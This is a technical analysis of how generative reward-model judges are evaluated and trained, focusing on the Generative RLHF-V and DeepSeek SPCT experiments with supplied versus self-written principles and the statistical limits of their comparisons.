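For Align-Anything, Ji and colleagues had ten annotators compare 100 pairs from each task. Agreement was 73.2% for text alone but 62.5% for image questions, with a spread of 7.3 points. When the annotators also gave written feedback, agreement on image questions rose to 70.5%. If these figures are agreement between two annotators, a perfect judge could match a single annotator's label on image questions 62.5% to 75% of the time without the feedback and 70.5% to 82% of the time with it. It could match labels that combine several opinions more often. If each of three annotators has a 75% chance of picking the choice most annotators would make, their majority vote matches that choice 84% of the time.

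Zhou and colleagues' judges reach roughly 80% accuracy on Align-Anything, above the range for plain preferences. This is possible because AI models helped to label the data, and a labeller that applies its dimensions consistently is easier to predict than a crowd. High accuracy on this set therefore partly reflects agreement with an AI labeller. The same applies to BeaverTails-V if GPT-4o labelled it.

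For safety, the ceiling depends heavily on what annotators are asked. In *BeaverTails* (2023), the text-only predecessor of BeaverTails-V, crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe. When they had to say which of two responses was less harmful, agreement fell to 60.91%, slightly below the 62.39% for helpfulness. By the formula above, no judge could match a single worker's harmlessness preference more than about 73% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models*, however, reports that annotators in MultiPref, a set with repeated human comparisons, were unanimous on harmlessness for 87% of the examples, while for 46% they took opposite sides on which response was better overall. This is probably because ordinary prompts produce few harmful responses, so annotators can agree that neither response is worse. BeaverTails has far more harmful material, and choosing between two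 harmful answers is harder.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a test set is only a sample of the pairs it could have contained. If a judge has a true accuracy of a, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent pairs is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

At 75% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If two judges' results are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √2 times as large, or 1.9 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±3.8 points. A difference between 77% and 74% on separate samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

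Test sets are often smaller. With the 590 test examples of BeaverTails-V, the margin of error for the difference between two accuracies is about ±4.9 points. Within one harm category of 29 examples, a single accuracy already has a standard error of 8 points. If the two results are independent, each sample needs nearly 600 pairs for a 5-point difference to equal its margin of error, and about 1,600 for a 3-point difference. Zhou and colleagues report out-of-distribution gaps of 3 to 5 points between judges with and without supplied principles, but they give neither error bars nor the number of pairs in each test.

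Their judges presumably saw the same test pairs, however, and this allows a tighter comparison. Suppose two judges see the same 1,000 pairs with these results:

- both are right on 690 pairs;
- only the first is right on 80;
- only the second is right on 50;
- both are wrong on 180.

The accuracies are again 77% and 74%. But the 870 pairs on which the judges do equally well say nothing about which is better. Only the other 130 count. If b is the number that only the first judge gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the standard error of the difference is

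√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is 1.1 points. The 95% margin shrinks to ±2.2, so the 3-point difference is now larger than its margin. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, likewise looks only at b and c.

Pairing helps because judges tend to fail on the same items. Both lose a point when a prompt is ambiguous or a label is mistaken. If the two judges had made their errors independently, they would have differed on about 370 of the pairs instead of 130, and pairing would have made almost no difference. To run the test, a reader needs each judge's verdict on each pair, or at least b and c, not just the two overall accuracies.

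Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. RM-Bench gets nine comparisons from each prompt, and BeaverTails-V has up to eight prompts about one image. A judge that misreads the image may get several of those prompts wrong. This correlation makes the effective sample smaller than the number of pairs.

They also treat the two judges as fixed. Retraining the same judge with a different random seed could change its accuracy, and a larger test set doesn't reduce this variation. *Diffusion Reward Models* repeats its evaluations with ten random seeds and reports confidence intervals, but it varies only the sampling at test time. To show that supplying principles makes a judge better or worse in general, a researcher would have to train several judges of each kind and compare the two groups.

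### Response order and leaked test data

A generative judge reads one response before the other and may favour whichever comes first or second. Suppose a judge picks the first response on 10% of pairs regardless of content and is right on 80% of the rest. It scores 82% if the preferred response always comes first and 72% if it always comes second. Shuffling the order gives an average of 77%. Testing every pair in both orders also reveals the bias, because the judge changes its choice on the affected pairs when the responses are swapped.

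When Zhou and colleagues score responses for training a policy, they average the scores from both presentation orders, which cancels any fixed bonus for coming first. They don't say whether they did this in the accuracy tests. If they didn't, a position bias that affects two judges equally would slightly shrink the difference between them. The bias would be a bigger problem if supplying a list of principles changed how strongly a judge favours the first response, because that would look like a change in judgment.

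Leakage is harder to rule out. A test pair may be in the judge's own preference data, or two datasets may take prompts and images from the same older source. Align-Anything uses 24 such sources, and LLaVA-Critic also uses several. Zhou and colleagues report no check for overlap. The experts could also benefit if the makers of a test set split BeaverTails-V by prompt and not by image, because the remaining data used to train an expert would contain the test images with other questions.

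The base model may also have seen test data before any of this training. Zhou and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-VL, whose technical report dates from February 2025. LLaVA-Critic and MLLM-as-a-Judge came out in 2024, so the model could have been trained on their data. BeaverTails-V came out in March 2025, so its data probably wasn't included. Since the judges with and without supplied principles share a base model, leakage should raise both accuracies and mostly cancel out when they are compared. It is a bigger problem for claims about how well either judge generalises.

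Developers can leak a test set without training on it by choosing the settings that score best on it. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* used RewardBench v2 to search for its reward model's architecture, and the best scores of the candidate designs ranged from 54.8% to 62.9%. The paper then reports 65.6% on the same benchmark for the final model, with different sampling settings. Some of that figure may reflect the search. The results on the four other benchmarks are better evidence because the search didn't use them.

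### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

None of these precautions shows why a judge chose a response. A new test set reveals that a judge relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the emoji that o3-mini praised, only if that feature no longer predicts the labels. An easy check would be to report the judge's accuracy beside that of a rule that chooses by length alone. RM-Bench addresses the same problem by varying the length, formatting and style of its responses.

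Wang, Huo and colleagues look inside the reward model instead. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has separate tests for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each test works as follows:

1. Take a trained reward model and freeze it.
2. Give it a prompt with a single response, and read off the final internal state from which it would normally compute a score.
3. Train a small linear classifier to predict a human label from that state, such as "harmful" or "harmless".
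4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 new responses.

If the classifier succeeds, the reward model's internal state contains information about that dimension. The easy version has two labels per dimension, and the hard version adds a third between them, such as "minorly harmful".

Reward models with similar averages can differ widely on individual dimensions. On the easy version, GPM-Gemma-2B and RM-Gemma-2B, both built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, average 74.6% and 74.4%. GPM-Gemma-2B gets 74.0% on harmlessness and 63.8% on helpfulness, while RM-Gemma-2B gets 54.5% and 71.7%. The first would therefore suit someone who wanted a judge for safety, and the second someone who wanted one for general help. Wang and colleagues found that no reward model ranked high on all six dimensions.

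The absolute accuracies need careful interpretation, though. One baseline, a reward model trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open preference data, averages 75.2% on the easy version. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained from the same chat model on a large amount of preference data, reaches 79.6%, and about two-fifths of the difference comes from harmlessness. On complexity, five different reward models all score 90.9%. The simplest explanation is that their classifiers always predict the more common label, in which case the score doesn't measure what the reward models represent.

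To test whether the benchmark predicts policy performance, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and then trained a policy on each. For every dimension, the reward model's accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how often the policy's responses beat the starting model's. This is encouraging, but more preference data could improve accuracy and win rate separately, so the correlation doesn't show that better representation of a dimension causes better policies.

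A classifier can also find information that the reward model never uses. For example, the internal state may record that a response is long even if the score doesn't depend on length. Wang and colleagues try to get closer to measuring what the model uses by grouping internal states under each label and measuring how far a new response lies from the centre of each group. They take a short distance to mean that the score relies on that dimension. A question about making a pipe bomb is close to the harmlessness groups, but perhaps only because of its topic.

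The distances do have some use in filtering training data. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues dropped samples that lay far from every group because they expected the reward model's scores for them to be less reliable. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with about 57% when they kept all samples and 54.3% when they dropped the same number at random.

Researchers can also read a generative judge's stated principles and check them one at a time, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues did with their local verdicts. This shows when a judge states a sensible criterion but misapplies it, though it doesn't establish that the criterion influenced the final choice. Testing that requires changing the principle while keeping the pair the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

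## Training experiments with and without reference principles

Researchers can test whether written principles help a judge by training two judges that differ only in whether the prompt contains a list of principles. Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison in May 2025, near the end of a larger study of how to train chatbots that answer questions about images, and later published the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. The larger study is described first because it shows what the judges without a list had learned.

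### Four judges from one base model

The main comparison starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that can already follow instructions. Using the 30,000 pairs from Align-Anything, Zhou and colleagues compare four reward models:

- a score-only model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss;
- the base model with no further training, which writes criteria, a comparison and scores on request;
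- a supervised judge, fine-tuned to write out the dataset's annotation principle and the scores recorded for each response;
- a verdict-trained judge, which writes its own criteria and learns by reinforcement learning from the verdict reward.

The verdict-trained judge went through the data twice, in batches of 360 pairs with eight judgments per pair. That comes to about 167 batches and 480,000 judgments.

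Zhou and colleagues illustrate the training with a photo of a pink ice cream and a question about its flavour. One response answers strawberry. The other explains that pink ice cream could have several flavours and settles on strawberry or raspberry, and the annotator prefers this one. If the judge favours the first response for being concise and scores the two 7 and 4, the reward is −1. If it favours the second for its detail and scores them 3 and 8, the reward is +1. Zhou and colleagues use the example to show how a judge infers the annotators' principle, but it has the same ambiguity as the ocean pair, because "more detailed", "more careful about what a photo can show" and "longer" would all lead to a reward of +1.

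The supervised judge gets more information than the verdict-trained one because it learns from the recorded scores, which show how far apart two responses are as well as which is better. Zhou and colleagues rescaled these scores to match the other judge's range. But the supervised judge has to reproduce the same principle for every pair. In describing its training target, Zhou and colleagues mention only the principle and the scores, although one of their diagrams includes reasoning. If the supervised judge does worse, the cause could be the fixed principle, the lack of a written comparison to learn from, or imitation itself. Imitation is a serious possibility because Mahan and colleagues' judge barely improved when it imitated its own correct judgments, which did not all repeat one principle.

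### The ranking and the 20.4% gain

On all three out-of-distribution preference sets, the generative judges were more accurate than the score-only model, and the verdict-trained judge was the most accurate. Zhou and colleagues show these accuracies in a bar chart and do not compare the supervised judge with the untrained one in their text.

The table shows how closely each judge's scores correlate with the human ratings on the separate scoring task from MLLM-as-a-Judge. In the grouped version, the judge compares each response with several others and averages the scores it gives that response.

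| Judge | Single comparison | Grouped comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Supervised | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Verdict-trained | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Supervised training made the scores less like the human ones, and verdict training hardly changed them. The base model was therefore nearly as good at this task before any training on preference labels. This fits the earlier point that a language model already encodes a good deal about what makes an answer good. The verdict reward also depends only on which of two scores is higher, so it does little to improve the distances between them.

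Averaging over a group helped every judge, including the untrained one. The verdict-trained judge gained the most, 0.06, which moved it from just below the untrained judge to just above it.

Zhou and colleagues also claim an average accuracy improvement of 20.4% on out-of-distribution tasks, but they don't name the baseline. In their later comparison, the verdict-trained judge averages 75% on the three sets. If the improvement is 20.4 percentage points, the baseline averaged about 55%, little better than guessing. If it is relative, the baseline averaged about 62%. The baseline is most likely the score-only model, since they present their method as a replacement for it, but it could also be the untrained judge.

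The 20.4% doesn't measure the benefit of inferring principles with either baseline. The score-only model differs from the verdict-trained judge in its output, its loss function and its use of written reasoning. The untrained judge and the verdict-trained judge both write their own criteria, so a gain over the untrained judge would show the effect of verdict training, not the effect of the principles' source.

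### Training with a list in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a judge with supplied principles, and compared it directly with the judge that had to infer its own.

| Preference set | Inferred principles | Supplied principles | Effect of supplying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align-Anything (training distribution) | 79% | 83% | 4 points higher |
| BeaverTails-V | 78% | 73% | 5 points lower |
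| LLaVA-Critic | 79% | 76% | 3 points lower |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 68% | 63% | 5 points lower |
| Mean of the last three | 75% | 71% | 4 points lower |

The judge with supplied principles is 12 points less accurate on the unfamiliar sets than on Align-Anything, while the judge without them is 4 points less accurate. With these figures, supplied principles still give higher overall accuracy if fewer than about 48% of the pairs a developer expects to judge are unfamiliar.

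Zhou and colleagues describe the Align-Anything result as accuracy "on the training dataset" and don't mention setting any pairs aside. If they tested the judges on the same pairs they trained them on, some of the 83% could come from memorising individual labels.

It's also not obvious why a list of principles should help on the training distribution. If every prompt contains the same list, it doesn't distinguish one pair from another, and a judge could in principle learn to apply the same criteria from the labels. The list most likely speeds up learning, because a judge that has it doesn't need to search for criteria and can get further in two passes through the data. This agrees with the earlier argument that fixed principles make learning steadier.

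But faster learning could also explain the losses elsewhere. By the end of the second pass, the judge with the list may have fitted the training data more closely, including quirks that don't carry over to other datasets. Zhou and colleagues report in a separate experiment that judges trained for five passes became easier to mislead, so overtraining is a risk with this method.

One could test this by training the judge without a list until it also reached 83% on held-out Align-Anything pairs, then comparing the two judges on the unfamiliar sets. If the average for the judge without a list fell to about 71% on those sets, close fitting would be a more likely cause of the losses than the list. If it stayed at 75%, the list would be the more likely cause.

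### Rigid lists and tailored criteria

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the rigid use of supplied lists, which they saw in their case studies. Their appendix includes an example from the other judge, which had to find its own criteria. In it, a user provides a screenshot of a cruise company's website and asks how to find a 10-day cruise from San Francisco to Alaska in June 2023. The first response describes such a cruise as if the page were advertising it, with a ship, a departure date and a price, and then briefly explains how to search. The second says it can't operate the website but gives one step each for the destination, departure port, date and duration. The annotator preferred the second response.

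The verdict-trained judge wrote four criteria:

1. the response should guide the user step by step;
2. the instructions should match what the user has to do on this website;
3. they should cover every step needed to find this particular cruise;
4. they should be easy to read and follow.

The judge found the first response too vague about the site's layout, and gave scores of 4 and 8. The verdict is correct. The criteria are more specific than Align-Anything's annotation principle, "instruction following, clarity and informativeness", but close to it. Following this instruction requires step-by-step guidance, readability is a form of clarity, and covering every step is a form of informativeness. The judge seems to have adapted general criteria to the request, which a judge with that principle in its prompt could also do.

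The judge's comparison also never discusses whether the screenshot really advertises the cruise that the first response describes, though its own criteria should have covered this. If the screenshot doesn't, that would be the most serious error. The judge also gives no weights for its criteria, although the scoring prompt requires them. The criteria in this example are tailored but not especially thorough.

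Zhou and colleagues don't print the other judge's output for this pair, so readers can't see what rigid use of the list looked like or whether it led to a wrong verdict. The second response would probably win on instruction following alone. A more informative example would be a pair on which the two judges disagree, with both judgments printed in full.

The four criteria in the cruise example fit the request more than the responses. Someone who had seen the question and the screenshot, but neither answer, could have written all four. Tailoring criteria to the responses has its own risk because, according to *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (2026), a judge that reads an answer before writing its criteria tends to write criteria that favour that answer. The paper proposes having the judge write the criteria from the question alone.

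A judge that writes criteria from the question alone would also help to explain Zhou and colleagues' result. If their supplied principles were a fixed list, the judge that inferred its criteria differed from the judge given the list in two ways. It could adapt its criteria to each prompt, and it wrote them after reading the responses. A judge that saw only the question would share just the first difference. If it did as well as the judge that also read the responses, the advantage would come from fitting the criteria to the prompt. If it did no better than the judge with the fixed list, the advantage would come from reading the responses first.

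### Which principles the judge received

The meaning of the result also depends on which principles Zhou and colleagues supplied, and their preprint doesn't identify them. They call the principles "given" and "predefined", and in their introduction they describe selecting from a "reference set". The obvious candidate is the three-part annotation principle for Align-Anything, but a set from which the judge selects could be longer. Their project page repeats the accuracies but doesn't include the text of the principles.

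The scoring prompt in Zhou and colleagues' appendix tells the judge to generate criteria and then to state potential "other" criteria specific to the query. That wording would make more sense after a general list, which is a small clue that the supplied principles were inserted there. If they were, and the rest of the prompt was unchanged, the judge could still add its own criteria. The experiment would then compare a list plus the judge's own criteria with the judge's own criteria alone, so the loss would come from adding the list, not from preventing the judge from inferring criteria.

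It is also unclear what the input contained when Zhou and colleagues tested the judge on the other datasets. The three possibilities lead to different conclusions.

The judge may have kept its training list of principles throughout. If that list was the Align-Anything principle, the judge had instructions about helpfulness while it judged safety on BeaverTails-V. Some loss would then be expected, and someone who knew the new criterion could try to fix it by rewriting the list. But the loss on MLLM-as-a-Judge is just as large as the loss on BeaverTails-V, whereas a mismatched list would probably do the most harm on the safety set and less where the criteria are closer to general helpfulness. This counts slightly against a mismatched list as the whole explanation, but the losses are too similar and too uncertain to rule it out.

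Zhou and colleagues may have replaced the list for each test with the new dataset's principles. They had these principles available, because they used them as hints in another experiment. If they did replace the list, the result would be much stronger evidence against supplying principles, since the judge would have lost accuracy even with a description of the right criteria. Training with one list might have left the judge bad at applying others, or a general description may be less useful than criteria written for the specific case.

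The judge may have been given **no list at all**. It would then have had to write criteria from scratch, with little or no practice, and a loss of 4 points would be rather modest. This is the least likely of the three possibilities, because Zhou and colleagues say the guided judge based its analysis rigidly on predefined principles, which implies that it was given them.

To distinguish these cases, one would train judges with and without a list of principles, then test each with no list, with the training list and with the new dataset's own list. If the judge trained with a list caught up when given the new dataset's list, the problem would have been a mismatch between the list and the dataset. If it still did worse than the other judge under all three conditions, the training itself would be the cause.

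### One training run for each condition

Zhou and colleagues report no error bars, repeated training runs, or other wordings of the supplied principles. They round accuracies to whole percentage points, so the 3-point difference on LLaVA-Critic could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 points, even without sampling error.

The judge with inferred principles wins on all three unfamiliar sets, but if there was only one training run per condition, these wins are not independent, because the same two judges produced all three comparisons. If training happened to leave the judge with the list slightly worse at reading images, it would do worse on every set for a reason unrelated to principles.

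Zhou and colleagues give no figures from which to estimate how much a judge's accuracy varies when it is retrained with a new random seed. If the standard deviation on an unfamiliar set were 2 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A 5-point gap is less than twice that and could be due to chance. With five judges in each condition, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages would fall to about 1.3 points, and a 5-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

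Testing several wordings would show whether supplied principles in general reduce accuracy elsewhere or whether this text happened to be a poor one, which a single wording can't show. The wording could matter because "clarity" could lead a judge to prefer short answers, while "explains each step so that a beginner can follow" could lead it to prefer long ones. A list of irrelevant remarks of the same length would also be a useful control, to show whether any extra text in the prompt has a similar effect.

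The experiment is reasonable evidence that supplying principles during training can make a judge less accurate on new data. It is weak evidence of how large the loss usually is, and it does not show what causes the loss.

### Other training comparisons

Several newer reward models use related methods, but most of their reported gains come from changing something other than the source of the principles.

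Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, try to overcome the shortage of preference labels for images and video. They train a judge in three stages:

1. The judge learns from text-only preference pairs, of which there are far more. The parts of the model that process images stay frozen.
2. It learns from image and video pairs in which captions replace the images and videos.
3. It learns from a limited number of pairs with the actual images and videos.

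In all three stages, the judge writes its reasoning and then a verdict, and earns one point for a correct format and one for a correct verdict. In the second and third stages, it earns another 0.2 points for naming the type of task correctly. None of these rewards depends on the criteria in its reasoning.

Between the second and third stages, Wang and colleagues also transfer the judge's reasoning from captions to images. The caption-trained judge writes several judgments of a pair, and the researchers keep the highest-confidence judgment that has the correct format and agrees with the majority verdict. The judge then learns to write both the caption and this judgment from the image.

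Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 76.2% to 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, without additional preference labels for images or video. This supports part of Zhou and colleagues' claim, since a judge trained on verdicts for one kind of data became better at judging another. However, Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned the judge on written rationales from public data such as HelpSteer3 before the first stage. It may have learned some of its criteria there, so the gains don't show that it inferred its criteria from the labels.

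Comparing judges from different papers is unreliable because differences in training can have large effects. A new training schedule raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 9.3 points, more than twice the average gap between Zhou and colleagues' two judges. If one published judge uses a rubric and another doesn't, a 4-point difference between them could easily come from the training data or schedule.

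*GenAlign* (2026) presents a rubric-based judge for images that also learns by reinforcement learning from checkable rewards. Its main aims are to reduce position bias, which it identifies as a severe problem for generative reward models, and to use less computation. The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy on image reward-model benchmarks, but this overall result doesn't separate the contributions of the rubric, the reinforcement learning and a correction for position bias applied during training. An experiment could isolate the rubric's effect by keeping the correction in both conditions and changing only the source of the criteria.

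Two text experiments described earlier come closer, because each compares training on verdicts alone with training that also uses written reasons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues added both reference principles and a second model that checked each criterion, so their gain can't be attributed to the principles alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues added a reward for matching human reasons.

Written information helped in both of these experiments but reduced accuracy on new data in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The form of the information may explain the difference. Chen's and Wang's teams guided training with reasons or principles written for individual pairs, without putting them in the judge's prompt. Zhou and colleagues apparently put general principles in the prompt. A reason written for one pair adds information that the label lacks, such as which error was decisive, while a general list gives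 the same advice for every pair.

The experiments also differ in their models, data and rewards, so this explanation needs a separate test. A researcher could train three judges on the same pairs. The first would have a general list of principles in its prompt, the second would have principles written for each pair in its prompt, and the third would use the pair-specific principles only to compute its reward. If the first two both did badly on new data, the problem would be putting principles in the prompt. If only the first did badly, the problem would be that the list is too general.

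## Giving a trained reward model principles it did not write

A researcher can also study principles without training a second judge, by running one trained judge on the same pairs several times and changing only the principles. The judge may get no principles, its own, another model's, or a list that people wrote. In the earlier notation, the researcher sets p by hand and leaves P(verdict | p, pair) unchanged. Because there is only one trained model, a difference in random seed or training data can't explain a change in accuracy. But the new input may be unlike anything in the judge's training data.

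Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, ran tests of this kind in April 2025 while developing a new training method. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test a month later and contrasted their findings with those of the DeepSeek paper, but the two papers' results agree on most points.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

The DeepSeek method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), trains a judge to write its own principles before it criticises and scores the responses. Its main product is DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which starts from Google's Gemma-2-27B. The procedure has five steps:

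1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judges each training example three times. Liu and colleagues discard the judgments that give the top score to the wrong response. They also drop any example that the model got right all three times, because it is too easy.
2. The larger model judges examples once more with a hint in the prompt that names the best response. Again, only judgments that agree with the label survive. Gemma then learns to imitate the surviving judgments from both steps, about 186,000 in all, along with 1.07 million examples of general instructions.
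3. Reinforcement learning follows on 237,000 preference examples. The model writes four judgments of each and learns from the verdict reward.
4. At test time, the judge can write up to 32 judgments of the same responses, each with new principles and a shuffled order. The scores for each response are added up.
5. A second reward model, the "meta RM", can read every judgment and estimate whether it is correct. Only the better half of the judgments then count in the vote.

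Average accuracy over four benchmarks is 68.8% after the imitation steps alone and 69.9% after reinforcement learning. It rises to 71.0% with voting over 32 judgments, and to 72.8% with the meta RM.

In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for code that computes a Tribonacci sequence, and the label favours response 2. One judgment finds errors in both programs and gives each an 8. The other two find an error only in response 1 and score the pair 5 to 9 and 7 to 10. Voting adds the scores, so response 2 wins by 27 points to 20. The last two judgments use identical criteria and weights, with 40% for a correct calculation, and the tied judgment also begins with that criterion. The three judgments differ because of how the model read the code rather than which principles it chose.

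### Swapping the principles

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help on Chat Hard, a difficult part of the original RewardBench, and IFEval, the part of PPE Correctness that covers instruction following. They ran each judge without principles, with principles it wrote itself, and with "filtered" principles, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers selected. They later added DeepSeek-GRM-27B to the comparison. Each cell shows accuracy on Chat Hard, then on IFEval.

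| Judge | No principles | Its own | Filtered, from GPT-4o | From DeepSeek-GRM-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 / 56.0 | 75.9 / 55.6 | 77.8 / 57.5 | 78.1 / 58.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.8 | 68.0 / 57.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | – | 78.3 / 59.8 | 77.0 / 58.5 | (its own) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help an untrained model, while filtered ones help significantly. GPT-4o did gain little from its own principles, but Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard from its own, more than half of its total gain of 8.9.

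Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. Suppose a test set has 500 pairs and two versions of a judge disagree on 13% of them, as in the earlier example of paired results. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy is then about ±3 points. Gemma's difference of 8.9 points is well outside that margin, but GPT-4o's gains of 1.7 and 1.5 points over having no principles are within it.

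### Principles selected with the answer in hand

The bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues used the same labels to filter the principles and to grade the judges that received them. GPT-4o wrote principles and scores for each test pair four times, and the filter kept the principles whose scores agreed with the pair's label.

In the ocean pair, the label favours the answer with exactly two species. GPT-4o might write "gives the number of species requested" in three attempts and "offers the most information", which favours the longer answer, in the fourth. The filter removes the fourth. A judge given the remaining principles has one that points to the correct answer, and the selection itself gives it some information about the label.

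Filtering principles this way would improve accuracy even if the principles were worthless. If each principle favoured one of the two responses at random, the filter would keep only those that happened to favour the labelled winner, and a judge that followed them would always be right. So a gain from filtered principles doesn't show that they are good criteria. A developer also couldn't use the same filter on new pairs, because it requires the label that the judge has to predict. The experiment estimates how much well-chosen principles could help, but it doesn't supply a reference set that anyone could put into a prompt.

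Gemma's filtered principles came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Gemma scored 4 points higher on Chat Hard with them than with its own principles, but some of that gain may come from GPT-4o's better writing rather than from the filter. Testing Gemma with GPT-4o's unfiltered principles would separate the two effects.

The improvement is smaller than one might expect given how much the labels helped. GPT-4o had already reached the correct verdict with every principle that survived the filter, but when it was given those principles again, it was still wrong on 22% of Chat Hard and 42% of IFEval. Some of these errors must be on pairs where all four attempts had failed, so the filter had no principle to pass on. On the other pairs, a sound principle evidently wasn't enough to make the verdict reliable.

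Other results in the paper suggest that judges often apply principles incorrectly. Liu and colleagues read ten of DeepSeek-GRM's errors from each benchmark and found that the principles were mostly right. The errors came mainly from tasks such as counting and matching patterns, or from a lack of expert knowledge, and sometimes from the weights. Liu and colleagues also gave the judge the correct answer to each question in PPE Correctness as a reference. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% overall and from 59.8% to 75.9% on IFEval. If a user asks for exactly 300 words, any judge can write "the response should have 300 words", but it still has to count them. For such tasks, a way to check the answer is likely to help more than any list of principles.

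The meta RM is the closest thing in SPCT to a filter that works without the label. With 32 judgments, it raises accuracy from 81.8% to 85.7% on Chat Hard and from 61.0% to 70.4% on IFEval. But it takes the responses and the criticism as input as well as the principles, so it may select good criticism, or give higher scores to judgments that match its own scoring of the responses. There is some evidence for the second explanation. When only the judgment the meta RM scores highest counts, accuracy rises from 60.4% to 65.2% on PPE Correctness but falls from 69.7% to 65.2% on the RMB benchmark. The meta RM is a score-only model, and another score-only model that Liu and colleagues trained on compatible data shows the same pattern more strongly, with 66.7% on PPE Correctness and 57.9% on RMB.

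### Moving principles between models

The main objection to the filtered principles doesn't apply to DeepSeek-GRM's own, because the paper describes no selection by label. GPT-4o scored 2.2 points higher on Chat Hard and 2.7 points higher on IFEval with DeepSeek-GRM's principles than with its own. It also did slightly better than with the filtered principles. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that DeepSeek-GRM's principles are robust and transfer to other models.

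The criteria in DeepSeek-GRM's principles may explain GPT-4o's improvement, but DeepSeek-GRM had read both responses before writing them, so the principles could also reveal which response it preferred. DeepSeek-GRM is the more accurate judge on both test sets, so GPT-4o would improve even if it only picked up those preferences. One could check this by having DeepSeek-GRM write principles from the user's prompt alone and giving those to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o still improved, the improvement would be due to the criteria themselves.

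The transfer is also weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning than it might seem, because DeepSeek-GRM learned to write principles partly by imitating DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. To find out what reinforcement learning added, one would have to give GPT-4o principles written by the version of DeepSeek-GRM trained only by imitation.

DeepSeek-GRM lost 1.3 points on each test set when it used the filtered principles instead of its own. On 500 pairs, that is six or seven verdicts, which could easily be chance. Still, one would expect a gain, since the labels helped choose those principles. GPT-4o's results suggest that the filtered principles were slightly worse than DeepSeek-GRM's, by 0.3 and 0.8 points, which would account for part of the loss. The rest, if it is real, may arise because DeepSeek-GRM was not trained on another model's principles.

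Liu and colleagues also removed principle generation. The average over the four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, with a loss of 4 points on RewardBench and just under 2 on each of the others. This supports having the judge write principles, but a judge without them also writes less before it scores, so some of the loss could come from having less reasoning, regardless of its content.

The same experiment casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' suggestion that voting helps because each set of principles represents a perspective, so more samples cover the possible perspectives better. Voting over eight judgments improved the version without principles by 0.5 points, from 67.5% to 68.0%, and the full version by 0.7 points, from 69.9% to 70.6%. If varied principles were the main reason voting works, the difference between those gains should be larger. Perhaps voting mostly averages out mistakes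 in the criticism, as it did in the Tribonacci example.

### The hint test in Generative RLHF-V

Once training was done, Zhou and colleagues gave their judges the principle used to annotate each unfamiliar preference set. The untrained and supervised judges became more accurate, but the verdict-trained judge became less accurate. The paper's text reports only the direction of these changes, and a bar chart shows their sizes.

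These principles were chosen without using the label of any individual pair, so the objection about filtering doesn't apply to the gains. The principles also came from the set under test, so the verdict-trained judge lost accuracy even when given a description of the right criteria. In the second invented case, a judge with the correct new rule in its prompt did better than one that had to infer it. That case assumed that the judge could apply the rule it was given, and the verdict-trained judge's loss of accuracy casts doubt on that assumption.

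Zhou and colleagues think that the supervised judge overfitted its training data and can't write suitable principles for new pairs, so a supplied principle helps it. They think reinforcement learning had already taught the other judge to find more targeted principles in the responses, so a fixed general principle could only interfere.

A simpler explanation is that the added text was unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues put the principle in the judge's output instead of its prompt, so the judge had to continue as if it had written the principle itself. In training, the verdict-trained judge had continued only from criteria it sampled itself. The verdict reward improved P(verdict | p, pair) for principles p like those, but the judge got no practice with a dataset's annotation guidelines.

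This explanation also fits the other two judges. The supervised judge had learned to write an annotation principle before its scores, so the hint matched its training in form and position, and the hint's content suited the new data better. The untrained judge had no habits from preference training for the hint to disrupt. Both explanations therefore predict all three results, and the hint test can't distinguish between them.

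Liu and colleagues' swap offers a little outside evidence for the unfamiliarity explanation. The filtered principles they gave DeepSeek-GRM were specific to each pair, so unfamiliarity can explain its loss, but the use of fixed, general principles can't. I would not put much weight on a loss of 1.3 points, though, and the two judges differ in size and training.

A direct test would be to rewrite the annotation principle in the judge's own format, with specific criteria and weights, and insert it at the same place. If the loss disappeared, that would show that the form of the text had caused it.

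The position of the hint matters for another reason. If the hint replaced the line where the judge normally lists its criteria, the test measured the effect of swapping the judge's own criteria for general ones. Adding a principle to the prompt, where the judge could still write its own criteria, might do less harm.

### How far the two papers disagree

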